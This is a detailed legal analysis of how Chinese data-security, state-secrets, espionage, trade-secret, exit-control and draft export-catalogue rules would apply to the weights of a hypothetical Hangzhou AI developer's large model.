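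None of this directly binds the Hangzhou company, because it is not in Beijing. According to Gong and colleagues, the 2024 list for Zhejiang, the company's province, covers only business-to-business e-commerce and clearing and settlement. They also report that a free trade zone may refer to another zone's list for a sector instead of drafting its own. Zhejiang could therefore adopt Beijing's AI section, including its ambiguity.

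### Arguments that weights qualify

#### Weights can reproduce training data

If a training set contains important data and the model can reproduce it, a copy of the weights is partly a copy of that data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of various books open-weight models had memorised. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

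Because the researchers had the weights, they could get the probability the model gave to each correct token and multiply the 50 probabilities together, instead of sampling thousands of answers. They counted a passage as memorised if the result was above one half, which requires an average probability of about 98.6 percent per token, since 0.986⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

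The experiment shows that weights can contain long, recoverable passages of text. It also shows that memorisation is very uneven, probably because a famous book is copied and quoted so often online. A confidential record that appears once in 40 trillion tokens is much less likely to be recoverable, although the company would have to test this on its own model.

The amount of training data that can be recovered also matters. Geopolitechs reports that Beijing's 2024 reference rules treat personal information as important data once it covers more than 10 million people, or 1 million for sensitive information, or 100,000 for especially sensitive kinds such as medical information. If the Hangzhou company trained on the medical records of 2 million people and the model could reproduce the records of 0.1 percent of them, 2,000 people would be affected. That would be a serious privacy failure but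 far below the 100,000 threshold. The model would have to reproduce more than 5 percent of the records to exceed it.

The training set in this example would be important data under the same rules, whether or not the weights are. The company should therefore classify the two separately, especially because the draft export catalogue has its own rule for models trained on important or core data. Article 19 of the regulations requires providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security of their training data, but does not mention the resulting models.

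#### Weights embody national technological strength

Factor f closely fits an unreleased frontier model, because the model may be among the country's best technical achievements and a foreign rival that obtained it would save years of work. Beijing's entries on source code and algorithm parameters reflect the same concern about competitiveness.

But the factor does not remove the need to show harm. Every successful company owns something that helps China compete, and the standard's note about data that affects only the organisation itself would mean little if commercial value were enough. The company could also point out that other Chinese developers publish the weights of capable models for free. If its own model is only slightly better than those, its loss would hardly change China's position. This argument is weaker if the model is well ahead, and weaker still if the state paid for it.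 Beijing's automotive section lists key technology that national research programmes support, if it is sensitive enough.

#### Weights relate to export-controlled items

Factor f also covers data about items whose export China prohibits or restricts, including source code and "key parameters". Model weights are also called parameters, but that shared word does not show that the factor covers them. The phrase appears beside chip layouts, technical plans and test reports, so it most naturally means the important specifications of a product. Still, if China restricts the export of a model, the model's weights would fit the factor's purpose, because they are at least as revealing as its source code.

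The draft catalogue is not yet in force, so it is a weak basis for this argument today. Recent lists also separate the two regimes more clearly. The AI section of the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* listed data related to technologies in the export catalogue as important data. The current edition dropped that entry and added a note that such exports follow the Export Control Law and the Foreign Trade Law. Shanghai's list, *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*, has the same note in its preface.

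These changes concern transfers abroad, so they do not stop a regulator from treating the weights as important data inside China. The industrial guidelines still count source code for export-controlled industrial products as important data. According to Conventus Law, meeting any one of the guidelines' criteria is enough, which is stricter than Appendix G. If the final catalogue covers the Hangzhou model and the guidelines cover the company, the argument based on the guidelines would become the strongest of the three.

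### What the company must do if its weights qualify

The company would need to name a person in charge of data security and have a body that manages it. Under Article 30 of the regulations, that person must have relevant expertise, belong to the company's management team and be able to report directly to the authorities. For certain types and quantities of important data, the company must also run background checks on this person and on staff in key positions.

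The company may already have some of these duties because of its training data. Under Article 28, anyone who handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must comply with Articles 30 and 32. Article 32 requires a report to the authorities if a merger or bankruptcy could affect the data's security. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, much of it from the web, could easily mention that many people.

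Article 31 requires the company to assess the risks before it provides important data to anyone else, handles it jointly with them or entrusts them to process it. Renting a cloud provider's computers to run the model could count as entrusting, depending on how much the provider does with the files. The company has to consider the recipient's honesty and record of compliance, whether the contract can effectively bind the recipient, and what a leak would do to national security. It must also supervise the recipient and keep records of the arrangement for at least three years.

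The company must carry out a separate assessment of all its data handling every year and send the report to its regulator at provincial level or above. The report describes the type, quantity and location of the important data but excludes its contents, so the company would not have to hand over the weights. Where the assessment overlaps with the MLPS test, Article 52 allows the results of one to count for the other. If the regulator believes the company's handling of the data might endanger national security, it can order the company to stop.

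Before sending the weights abroad, the company would have to pass the CAC's security assessment. According to Loeb & Loeb, the CAC had completed 298 assessments of data exports by March 2025, 44 of which involved important data. DLA Piper's *China CAC publishes official Q&As for cross-border data transfer regulation* (2025) reports that seven of those 44, or 16 percent, failed. Important data can therefore leave China, and most applicants succeeded, but few companies had applied. Approval also covers only the purpose, scope and scale that the CAC assessed. A licence to one foreign customer could fit within those limits much more easily than an open release.

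The fines depend on which duty the company breaks:

- **Failing to identify important data, appoint the security officer or carry out the assessment before sharing:** 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rising to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or the consequences are serious.
- **Sending important data abroad unlawfully:** 100,000 to 1 million yuan. The Chinese text of Article 46 of the Data Security Law adds a band of 1 million to 10 million yuan for serious cases, which DigiChina's translation omits.
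- **Violating the rules on core data in a way that endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests:** 2 million to 10 million yuan, with possible criminal liability.

In serious cases, the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, which would matter far more to a developer than the fine. A developer whose weights fall outside the higher classes can still be penalised, because Article 13 of the regulations requires a national security review of any data handling that may affect national security, whatever the data's class. Fines for ignoring that duty also reach 10 million yuan.

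### The link to export control

Article 25 of the Data Security Law allows the state to apply export controls to data in "controlled categories", in order to protect national security and interests and meet international obligations. It does not list the categories or set out a licensing procedure, so a company has to look for both in the export laws.

Classifying weights as important data and controlling their export are separate decisions. A small file of technical data could be a controlled item without being important data, and the reverse could be true of a database of hospital records. The CAC assesses whether a transfer of important data would endanger national security or the public interest, while MOFCOM decides on licences to export technology. Where both approvals are required, one does not replace the other.

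Article 25 is also less relevant to the draft catalogue than it may seem. Beijing's list distinguishes technical material about controlled items, which falls under the Export Control Law, from technology exports managed under the Foreign Trade Law. Article 25's wording fits the first group, but Announcement No. 48 relies on the Foreign Trade Law. The announcement therefore does not depend on Article 25, and MOFCOM can restrict the export of weights even if no data regulator classifies them as important data.

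### Applying the test to the Hangzhou model

If no regulator has contacted the Hangzhou company about its weights, a lawyer could be confident that the files are data, that no authority has confirmed them as important, and that the rules on important data do not require a CAC security assessment before the company sends them abroad. A public announcement covering the weights would change the last point, so the lawyer should check for new lists shortly before any transfer.

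It is much harder to predict what an official would decide after examining the model. If its capabilities are close to those of models anyone can download, and it has no unusual ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, general data is the better answer. If it is well ahead of those models, or tests show that it can break into well-defended networks, important data becomes more likely than not. The earlier conclusion that level 3 is the best-supported grade for the company's systems also supports important data, unless that grade rests on ordinary economic harm. Core data remains unlikely in either case.

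The company should write down how it applied Appendix G and the industrial guidelines, and give the same account of potential harm in its MLPS filing. A dated record would help if an official later argued that the software guidelines had applied all along. The company could also ask its regulator for a view, but the regulator might respond by notifying it that the weights are important data. The company would then have two months to apply for a security assessment if it wanted to keep sending the weights abroad.

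That two-month period works for a company that sends new records to its head office every day, because the authorities can still stop later transfers, but weights need to be sent only once. If the Hangzhou company lawfully sends all 4.8 terabytes to a foreign partner on Monday and receives a notice on Tuesday, the notice can restrict new versions of the model, but the partner already has a complete copy of this one.

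## When weights are secrets, and what that means for staff

A company that holds important data can still sell it and, with approval, send it abroad. State secrets are much more restricted, because only a limited group of people may know them. If the authorities classified the Hangzhou company's weights, it could no longer offer the model to the public, and its engineers would need permission to travel abroad. Classification is unlikely for an ordinary commercial model, but some government work could lead to it. Espionage, criminal and travel laws also affect staff who handle unclassified weights.

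### How something becomes a state secret

Under the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, a state secret is a matter that bears on national security and interests, has been classified through the legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a limited time. The subjects listed in Article 13 include science and technology, major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, national security work and criminal investigations. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows the revised Chinese text beside the old one.

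Weights would most naturally fall under the science and technology category of state secrets, or under defence if the company built the model for the armed forces. They qualify as secrets only if a leak could damage the state's security or interests, and the expected damage determines their grade of secrecy.

| Grade | Damage from a leak | Usual maximum period | Who can assign it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
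| Top secret (绝密) | Particularly serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
| Highly secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city-level bodies |
| Secret (秘密) | Ordinary | 10 years | Central, provincial and city-level bodies |

Ten years is a long time for an AI model to stay classified, but the body that classified it must review the decision every year and declassify the model if disclosure would no longer do harm. A model that leads the field when it is classified could meet that condition within two or three years, once anyone can download a better one.

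Officials normally classify information using lists that give the name, grade, secrecy period and permitted audience of each kind of secret. Under the secrecy administration's 2025 classification rules, these lists circulate only among the people concerned and can themselves be secret. The Hangzhou company may therefore be unable to check whether a list mentions AI models.

A matter can also meet the legal test without appearing on any list. In that case, the State Council's implementing regulations, in force since September 2024, require the organisation handling it to propose a grade, protect it provisionally and report it within 10 working days. The secrecy administration or its provincial office then has another 10 working days to decide.

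### Why a private company's weights are not secret by default

The Hangzhou company has no power to classify anything. Authorised bodies can delegate that power in writing, usually for up to five years, but mainly to organisations that regularly produce state secrets or do classified work for those bodies. "Regularly" means an average of at least six new secrets a year over the past three years. A company that trains a model with its own money for commercial customers is far from qualifying.

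Much of the secrecy law applies only to state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* describes the law's main targets as government agencies and enterprises with access to such secrets. Everyone in China has a general duty to keep state secrets, but that duty does not make a company's own files state secrets.

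Article 29 of the classification rules gives the company two further arguments. It forbids officials from classifying commercial secrets, and from classifying anything that is already lawfully public or whose audience they cannot control. The second ban is decisive for open-weight models, because officials cannot limit who knows the contents of files that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

The ban on classifying commercial secrets clearly stops an official from classifying weights just because they are valuable to their owner. It does not cover the case where a commercial model later turns out to have serious military uses. An official could then argue that the weights were no longer merely a commercial secret, and the rules contain no test for settling the disagreement.

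### How weights could become secret

The state can fund classified research, though state funding alone does not make a model secret. The body that commissions a classified project should identify its "secret points", the specific content that needs protection, and a grant agreement could name the trained weights as one of them. Before training starts, a company that accepts public money should settle whether the weights will be secret, because it may be unable to publish or sell them afterwards.

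A developer can receive secrets through a contract with a military or government customer. The Central Military Commission sets the lists for military secrets. A company working on a classified system must protect the secrets it receives, but if the customer only wants a standard model, the developer may not need to see any. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that government and military users who hold the weights can run a model offline and fine-tune it (train it further) on classified data. The customer's fine-tuned copy may then be secret while the developer's original remains an ordinary product.

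The clearest way for weights to become state secrets is through training on classified material. The implementing regulations require "derived classification" when an organisation's work summarises, edits together or elaborates on an existing secret. The new material takes the original's secrecy grade, secrecy period and permitted audience, and the organisation doesn't need classification authority to apply them.

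The rule on derived grades was probably written with reports and databases in mind. A model trained on classified reports does not obviously summarise them, and under the classification rules, work that does not summarise, edit together or elaborate on a secret should not receive a derived grade. But if users can get the model to reproduce or explain the reports, the weights contain them for practical purposes, and classification is hard to avoid. Tests that recover nothing from the model would help the company's case, but a better method might still recover something.

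Under the classification rules, material that contains several secret points takes the highest grade and longest period among them. Engineers cannot reliably find and remove what one document contributed to 2.4 trillion parameters, so they cannot separate out top-secret content the way an editor can move a paragraph into an annex. A single top-secret report in the training set could therefore make the whole model top secret for up to 30 years.

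Engineers can reduce the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing the results of fine-tuning in an adapter, a much smaller file of extra weights that the model loads alongside the originals. If only the adapter has learned from classified documents, the adapter can be marked as the secret point and the base model can remain unclassified.

The authorities could also classify the technology itself. The science ministry and the secrecy administration issued rules on scientific and technological secrets in 2015. The rules cover technology whose disclosure could weaken defence or public security, reduce China's scientific and technological competitiveness, hold back long-term development or harm foreign relations. An unreleased model well ahead of its rivals could meet the competitiveness test even if it weren't dangerous, and one with exceptional hacking ability could meet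 the defence test. There is no public record of China classifying a commercial language model this way, but a classification might itself be secret.

Finally, ordinary data can become secret when someone combines it. Article 35 of the classification rules covers combined data that reaches a certain precision or scale and meets the legal test for a secret. An organisation that handles such data must protect it and, if no list applies, report it to the central body in charge of the field. A model that could locate hidden military sites from thousands of public photographs would raise this question, even if each photograph was harmless on its own.

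### Work secrets

The 2024 law also recognises "work secrets". Article 64 covers matters that state bodies and organisations handling state secrets produce or obtain in carrying out their functions. These matters are not state secrets, but leaking them would have "certain adverse effects". The 2023 draft specified those effects as hindering the body's normal work or harming national security or the public interest. The final text leaves the details to separate rules. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) treats work secrets as a new and loosely defined category.

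A private developer's own weights would rarely qualify as work secrets, because training a commercial model is not an official function. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly concerns government staff. The Hangzhou company could still receive work secrets if a ministry gave it internal documents for fine-tuning. The ministry would have to protect those documents and would normally pass that duty on to the company through the contract. The company should therefore keep the resulting weights separate from its commercial models.

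### What the company must do with classified weights

**Storage and copies.** Anyone who copies a classified file needs approval and must protect the copy like the original. For top-secret files, that approval must come from the body that classified them or its superior. These rules are awkward for AI training, which regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If the Hangzhou company used 10,000 chips, its run would last about 40 days, and saving a checkpoint every four hours would produce about 240 copies totalling 1.2 petabytes. The company would presumably need approval for the whole schedule in advance, and would have to track the checkpoints and securely destroy those it no longer needed.

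**Networks.** Classified systems have their own three grades, set by the highest grade of material they hold. An approved body must test each system, and the secrecy authorities must clear it before use. Top-secret systems then need a risk assessment every year, and the others every two years. The Hangzhou company's MLPS level 3 result would not allow its cluster to hold classified weights, because the law forbids storing or processing state secrets on unclassified systems. The 2010 law banned any connection between classified computers and the internet. The 2024 law allows a connection with effective protection that meets state standards, but a public chatbot would still expose the model to people outside the permitted group.

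A company that does classified work must have existed for at least a year, have no criminal record and have had no leak in the past year. It also needs a formal secrecy qualification for some activities, including weapons research and building classified information systems. Installing a model in a ministry's classified network may count as building such a system. Staff who do classified work must normally be Chinese citizens. The company has to vet them before they take classified posts, train them and have them sign a secrecy pledge.

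**Sharing, publication and export.** The company must review anything it plans to publish. Giving a secret to a foreign organisation, or to that organisation's office in China, requires a review and a confidentiality agreement. Taking or sending classified files abroad needs approval, and the regulations generally forbid it for top-secret files. These requirements apply in addition to any export licence.

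The company must report an actual or suspected leak to the secrecy authorities within 24 hours. It can lose its secrecy qualification for serious violations, and individuals may face prosecution. The law provides compensation for staff whose rights are harmed by secrecy duties, but has no similar provision for a company that can no longer sell its model.

Platforms that host model files have duties too. Under Article 34, a network operator that finds a suspected state secret in its users' posts must stop transmitting it, keep the records and report it. A Chinese site that hosted a leaked classified adapter would have to take it down if the authorities told it to.

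### Espionage involving unclassified weights

The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, can apply to weights that nobody has classified as state secrets. Its definition of espionage already included stealing or illegally providing state secrets and intelligence, and the revision added "other documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests". Weights are data, so whether they are covered depends mainly on whether the particular model bears on national security. The law has no test for this, which leaves the state security organs considerable discretion.

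This part of the definition applies only if a foreign organisation or person carries out, directs or funds the activity, or if someone in China colludes with them. An engineer who copies the Hangzhou weights for a foreign competitor could meet that condition. An engineer who posts them online out of anger, with no foreign contact, probably would not, though other laws would apply. A lawful open release is even less likely to meet the definition, which covers only illegal provision.

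The law has a separate provision on cyberattacks by or for spy organisations against state bodies, critical information infrastructure and organisations that handle secrets. This provision may not cover an attack on an ordinary laboratory, but the wider provision on data could still cover the theft of that laboratory's weights for a foreign party. If the conduct is not serious enough to be a crime, the authorities can still detain an individual for up to 15 days or fine a company up to 500,000 yuan. If the company's illegal gains reach that amount, the fine can be up to five times those gains.

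### Crimes and trade secrets

The Criminal Law distinguishes between what someone took and who received it.

| Conduct | Article | Basic sentence | Aggravated cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing, buying or illegally providing state secrets or intelligence for a foreign party | 111 | 5 to 10 years; up to 5 in minor cases | 10 years to life |
| Illegally obtaining state secrets | 282 | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years |
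| Disclosing state secrets, deliberately or through negligence | 398 | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Infringing trade secrets | 219 | Up to 3 years | 3 to 10 years |
| Stealing, buying or illegally providing trade secrets for a foreign party | 219-1 | Up to 5 years | 5 years or more |

Article 113 also allows the death penalty for Article 111 offences that cause particularly grave harm.

For unclassified weights, the most important term in Article 111 is "intelligence". In a 2001 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court defined it as matters that concern national security and interests and are not yet public or should not be made public. Under the same interpretation, a missing secrecy mark is no defence for someone who knew, or should have known, that the material concerned national security. In a leak case, the secrecy authorities can decide afterwards whether the material was a state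 secret and at what grade.

If an engineer sold the Hangzhou weights to a foreign company and the model were an ordinary commercial one, Article 219-1 would be the natural charge. Test results showing that the model could break into defended networks would strengthen a charge under Article 111. Prosecutors could also use a company filing that described theft of the weights as a threat to national security.

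Trade secret law protects weights without any decision by the state. Rules in force since 1 June 2026 explicitly include data, algorithms, computer programs and code (Cheng, 2026, *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*). The information must have commercial value and not be publicly known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Unreleased weights easily meet the first two conditions, and access controls, logs and confidentiality agreements help with the third. The main benefit is that the company can act against a former employee or a competitor without showing any danger to the state. The company loses this protection once it releases the weights openly.

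### The proposal for a new offence

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed making the theft or leaking of proprietary AI technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law. According to the risk intelligence firm RANE, the officials also considered restricting funding for AI start-ups. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) linked the talks to concern over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and to similar restrictions in the United States.

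The proposal would probably need more legislation than its description suggests. The National Security Law mostly sets out principles and general duties, and leaves punishment to other laws. Only a statute can create a crime in China, so a ministry announcement would not be enough. The legislature would probably have to amend the Criminal Law, unless the authorities began to treat more AI technology as intelligence under Article 111.

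Deliberate theft of valuable weights is already a crime, but an engineer who carelessly exposes a company's unclassified weights would not normally commit one. A new national security offence that covered carelessness would put that engineer at risk of prison. It might also make staff slower to report their own mistakes, even though a quick report could limit the damage.

In August, Cheung and Wang still described the offence as an idea that officials had raised. In September, China's minister of state security called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that technology was outpacing existing laws. Officials had discussed export restrictions at the same meetings as the offence, and PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported that these became a public proposal in October.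 No public draft of the offence appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Limits on travel

Press reports of travel limits on AI staff go back to early 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities in several technology centres, including Zhejiang, had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States unless the trip was urgent. Those who went were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither identified a published rule. They are good evidence that officials put pressure on prominent people, but weak evidence of a general ban on AI engineers.

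In a more specific case in March 2026, authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they examined Meta's acquisition of the company, according to CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies trade controls. CISTEC was relaying press reports, so this too is not an official record. If the reports are correct, the authorities were already willing to use exit bans in AI cases before the new rules existed.

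Those rules are in State Council Decree No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other State Council departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. According to an official explanation, translated on the investor site Webull, one reason for the decree was that people who had left China had illegally transferred technology.

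CISTEC reads Article 4 as also allowing bans on people who have broken no export rule but may endanger national security. Song and Guan (2026) say in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that a violation is necessary and that a person's job or employer is not enough. The wording supports Song and Guan. But Article 4 grants only one of several powers, and some of the others do not require a violation.

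| Basis | Who it affects | Condition for refusing exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State secrets law, Article 45 | Staff in classified posts, who need approval for every trip | The trip would harm national security or cause major losses to national interests |
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5) | Any Chinese citizen | Departure may endanger national security or interests |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33 | Any Chinese citizen | Departure may harm national security or cause major losses to national interests |
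| Decree No. 841, Article 4 | Citizens who have violated export or technology trade rules | The violation may endanger industrial or technological security |

The decree therefore adds less new power than its publicity might suggest. Its main effect is to link export violations explicitly to travel. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) predicts that this will make Chinese companies more cautious about technology deals, which may take longer as a result.

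The decree's other exit bans run from six months to three years, but a commentary in a Shenzhen commerce agency's weekly bulletin notes that the ban for export violations under this part of Article 4 has no upper limit. It also notes that possible harm is enough for a ban.

The person should receive written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to challenge the decision. Officials can withhold that notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Every ban of this kind involves industrial or technological security, so officials may be able to use the exception often, and some people may only learn of a ban at the airport.

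Under the decree, an engineer at the Hangzhou company who has no classified post and has broken no rule can travel without permission. The practical risk comes from what the engineer takes along or can access from abroad. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage, portable devices or even conversations could transfer controlled technology, and they list AI researchers among the staff who need particular attention. A sensible precaution is to remove an engineer's access to the weights before a trip and keep a record of the removal.

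Staff who leave a classified post must return classified material, give up their access to classified systems and go through a cooling-off period, whose length the employer sets. During that period, state secrecy rules limit their travel and the jobs they can take. Their duty to keep the secrets continues after the period ends, so a former employee who remembers how a classified model works cannot use that knowledge for a new employer.

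## Testing a model against the export catalogue

The commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue that mainly determines whether an engineer who takes weights abroad is exporting controlled technology. The edition in force does not list large AI models as such. The draft of 16 October 2026 would add them. It would require an export licence for the Hangzhou model because of the model's size, even though training it took far less computation than the draft's limit.

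### Two export regimes

The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which is based on the Foreign Trade Law, is one of China's two regimes for controlling technology exports. It bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. Companies can freely export unlisted technologies but must register the contract. The commerce ministry's explanation of the rules, translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025), defines a technology export as a transfer from China to another country through trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation. Sending weights to a paying customer in Singapore clearly fits this definition.

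The second regime comes from the 2020 Export Control Law, which covers military, nuclear and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). According to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, the law is meant to protect national security and interests and to meet international duties such as non-proliferation. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* describes the catalogue and two dual-use lists as China's three main documents on controlled exports.

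Announcement No. 48 puts model weights in the first regime. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the ministries' July 2025 notice says that dual-use technologies fall under export control instead, and a model that can find weaknesses in military networks is dual-use in the ordinary sense. But the Export Control Law works mainly through lists, so in practice whether it applies depends on whether a list has an entry that fits the model.

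The Export Control Law also has a catch-all provision. Article 12 requires a licence for unlisted technology if the exporter knows, or should know, that it may endanger national security, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism. If the Hangzhou company learned that a foreign buyer wanted a small biology model for weapons research, it would need a licence under this law even if the model matched nothing in the catalogue.

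### How AI entered the catalogue

The ministries first issued the catalogue in 2001. Each entry has a name, a number and a set of "control points", which describe the techniques it covers. The number ends in J if China bans the export and in X if it requires a licence. An entry with a broad name may cover only a few techniques, so a company has to read the control points.

AI became politically important in the catalogue on 28 August 2020, when the ministries added technology for sending users personalised content based on data analysis. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, whose most valuable component was the algorithm that chooses videos for each user. Cui Fan, a trade law professor, counted changes to 53 items in the revision, 23 of them new, according to BestHub's *Will TikTok’s Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?*

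The new entry required ByteDance to get a licence before handing over TikTok's algorithm. It did not ban a sale of TikTok, but it gave the Chinese government a say in a deal between private companies. The episode is the closest precedent for weights, because the buyer wanted software that ByteDance could have copied to it quickly. It also shows that the ministries can add an entry while a deal is under negotiation.

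In the next revision, in December 2023, the ministries instead cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, deleting 34 and adding 4. Duan, Lu and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun (2024), in *因时而变*, called the changes good news for internet and AI companies with business abroad. They also found that the final version was shorter than the consultation draft, and that the ministries had narrowed or clarified some new entries on frontier technologies after comments from industry. The July 2025 edition mainly added battery and lithium technologies and changed nothing on AI.

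The current draft grew out of closed-door talks that became public in the summer of 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) says the talks began in June, led by the commerce ministry with the planning agency also involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that regulators were consulting AI and chip companies. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) names the AI companies as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) says the proposals also covered training data and chip designs.

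Companies seem to have influenced the published draft. Two lawyers from Dacheng, who took part in the discussions, compared it with a version from a few months earlier. They said officials had kept adjusting some AI control points as the industry developed and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Their comments appear in Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, which had an interest in presenting the process as consultative. The lawyers' remaining concern was whether clearer operating guidance would follow.

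### What the draft would control

The draft would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, which MOFCOM groups under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. An annex to the announcement sets out the entries. The large-model entries work as follows, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews.

| Large model | Proposed treatment |
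| --- | --- |
| Provides services after training on China's core data | Export ban |
| Provides services after training on China's important data | Licence |
| Took at least 10²⁶ operations to train | Licence |
| Has at least 2 trillion parameters | Licence |
| Has world-leading capability, meaning a place in the top ten | Licence |

A model needs to meet only one of the last three tests. The licence requirement then applies to its "core technology", which reportedly includes its weights, checkpoints and source code. Including checkpoints stops a company from avoiding the requirement by exporting a copy saved late in training instead of the finished model.

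The draft's large-model controls would leave out several common ways of doing business. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive answers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes that the controls also exclude models that developers have already published.

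#### The data entries

Yuyuan Tantian stresses that the two data entries apply to models of any size. A hospital model with 7 billion parameters could need a licence because of the patient records in its training set, while a general model with 1.9 trillion parameters might not. Under these entries, the weights count as a possible carrier of the data because models can memorise parts of it.

Read literally, the phrase "provides services" would exclude the Hangzhou model, which has no users yet. The Global Times English summary omits the phrase and describes the ban as covering the core technologies of models trained on such data. This broader reading makes more sense because a recipient can extract data from weights whether or not the developer ever launched a product, so the company would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

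The licence requirement for important data reportedly exempts models if such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of their training data. Rong's summary does not mention this exemption, so a company would need to check the annex for the exact wording and unit of measurement. If the unit is tokens, the Hangzhou company could have up to 40 billion tokens of important data among its 40 trillion and still qualify.

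That is a generous allowance for a large model. Medical records of 2 million people, at 2,000 tokens each, come to 4 billion tokens, or 0.01 percent of the Hangzhou training set. They would be 4 percent of the training set for a hospital model trained on 100 billion tokens. The Hangzhou company could use the exception, but the hospital developer could not. The smaller model would probably reproduce the records at least as readily. An exception based on a fixed quantity of important data, or on how much of it a tester can recover, would match the risk better.

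The unit matters most for training sets that mix text with images. Suppose the 40 trillion tokens include 10 million satellite pictures that count as important data, and each picture takes up 5 megabytes and becomes 1,000 tokens. The pictures would make up 0.025 percent of the tokens, so the model would qualify for the exception by that measure. But if the text takes about 4 bytes per token, the pictures would make up 50 of roughly 210 terabytes, or 24 percent, and the model would fail to qualify by a wide margin.

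#### Agents, chips and cyber tools

The other AI entries cover technology around the model. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it plan and carry out tasks. The draft would require a licence for agent technology that can plan chains of at least 20 subtasks, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or use at least 200 outside tools, with minimum scores for accuracy or success in each case. A separate test covers fast decision-making systems that beat 90 percent of people at standard games. The draft would ban exports of agents that reach the high-performance level and mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The chip entries cover designs for advanced processors and memory, and the cluster entries cover systems with at least 10,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI). The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and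 mutate malicious code, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

These entries could matter for weights below the large-model thresholds. Developers increasingly train models to plan and use tools, so part of an agent's ability is in its weights. If the agent entry covers those weights, a model with 300 billion parameters might need a licence because it can use 200 tools. If the entry covers only the surrounding software, the company could export the weights without a licence and leave the customer to build that software. Rong discusses the companies' agent frameworks, which suggests that the entry covers only the software.

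The malicious-code entry is more worrying for a developer because it is a ban. Most strong programming models can write some malicious code, so a broad reading would stop China from exporting them. That would be hard to reconcile with the commerce ministry's statement, reported in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technology. The entry more plausibly covers tools and models built to produce malicious code. If the Hangzhou company fine-tuned a version of its model to write malware for security exercises, it should assess that version separately from the original.

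### Applying the tests to the Hangzhou model

Training the Hangzhou model took 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Roughly two of the six run the model forward to make a prediction, and the other four calculate how to correct the weights.

| Test | Threshold in the draft | Hangzhou model | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | 10²⁶ operations | 1.44 × 10²⁵ | No |
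| Parameters | 2 trillion | 2.4 trillion | Yes |
| Capability | Global top ten | Unreleased, so unranked | Unknown |

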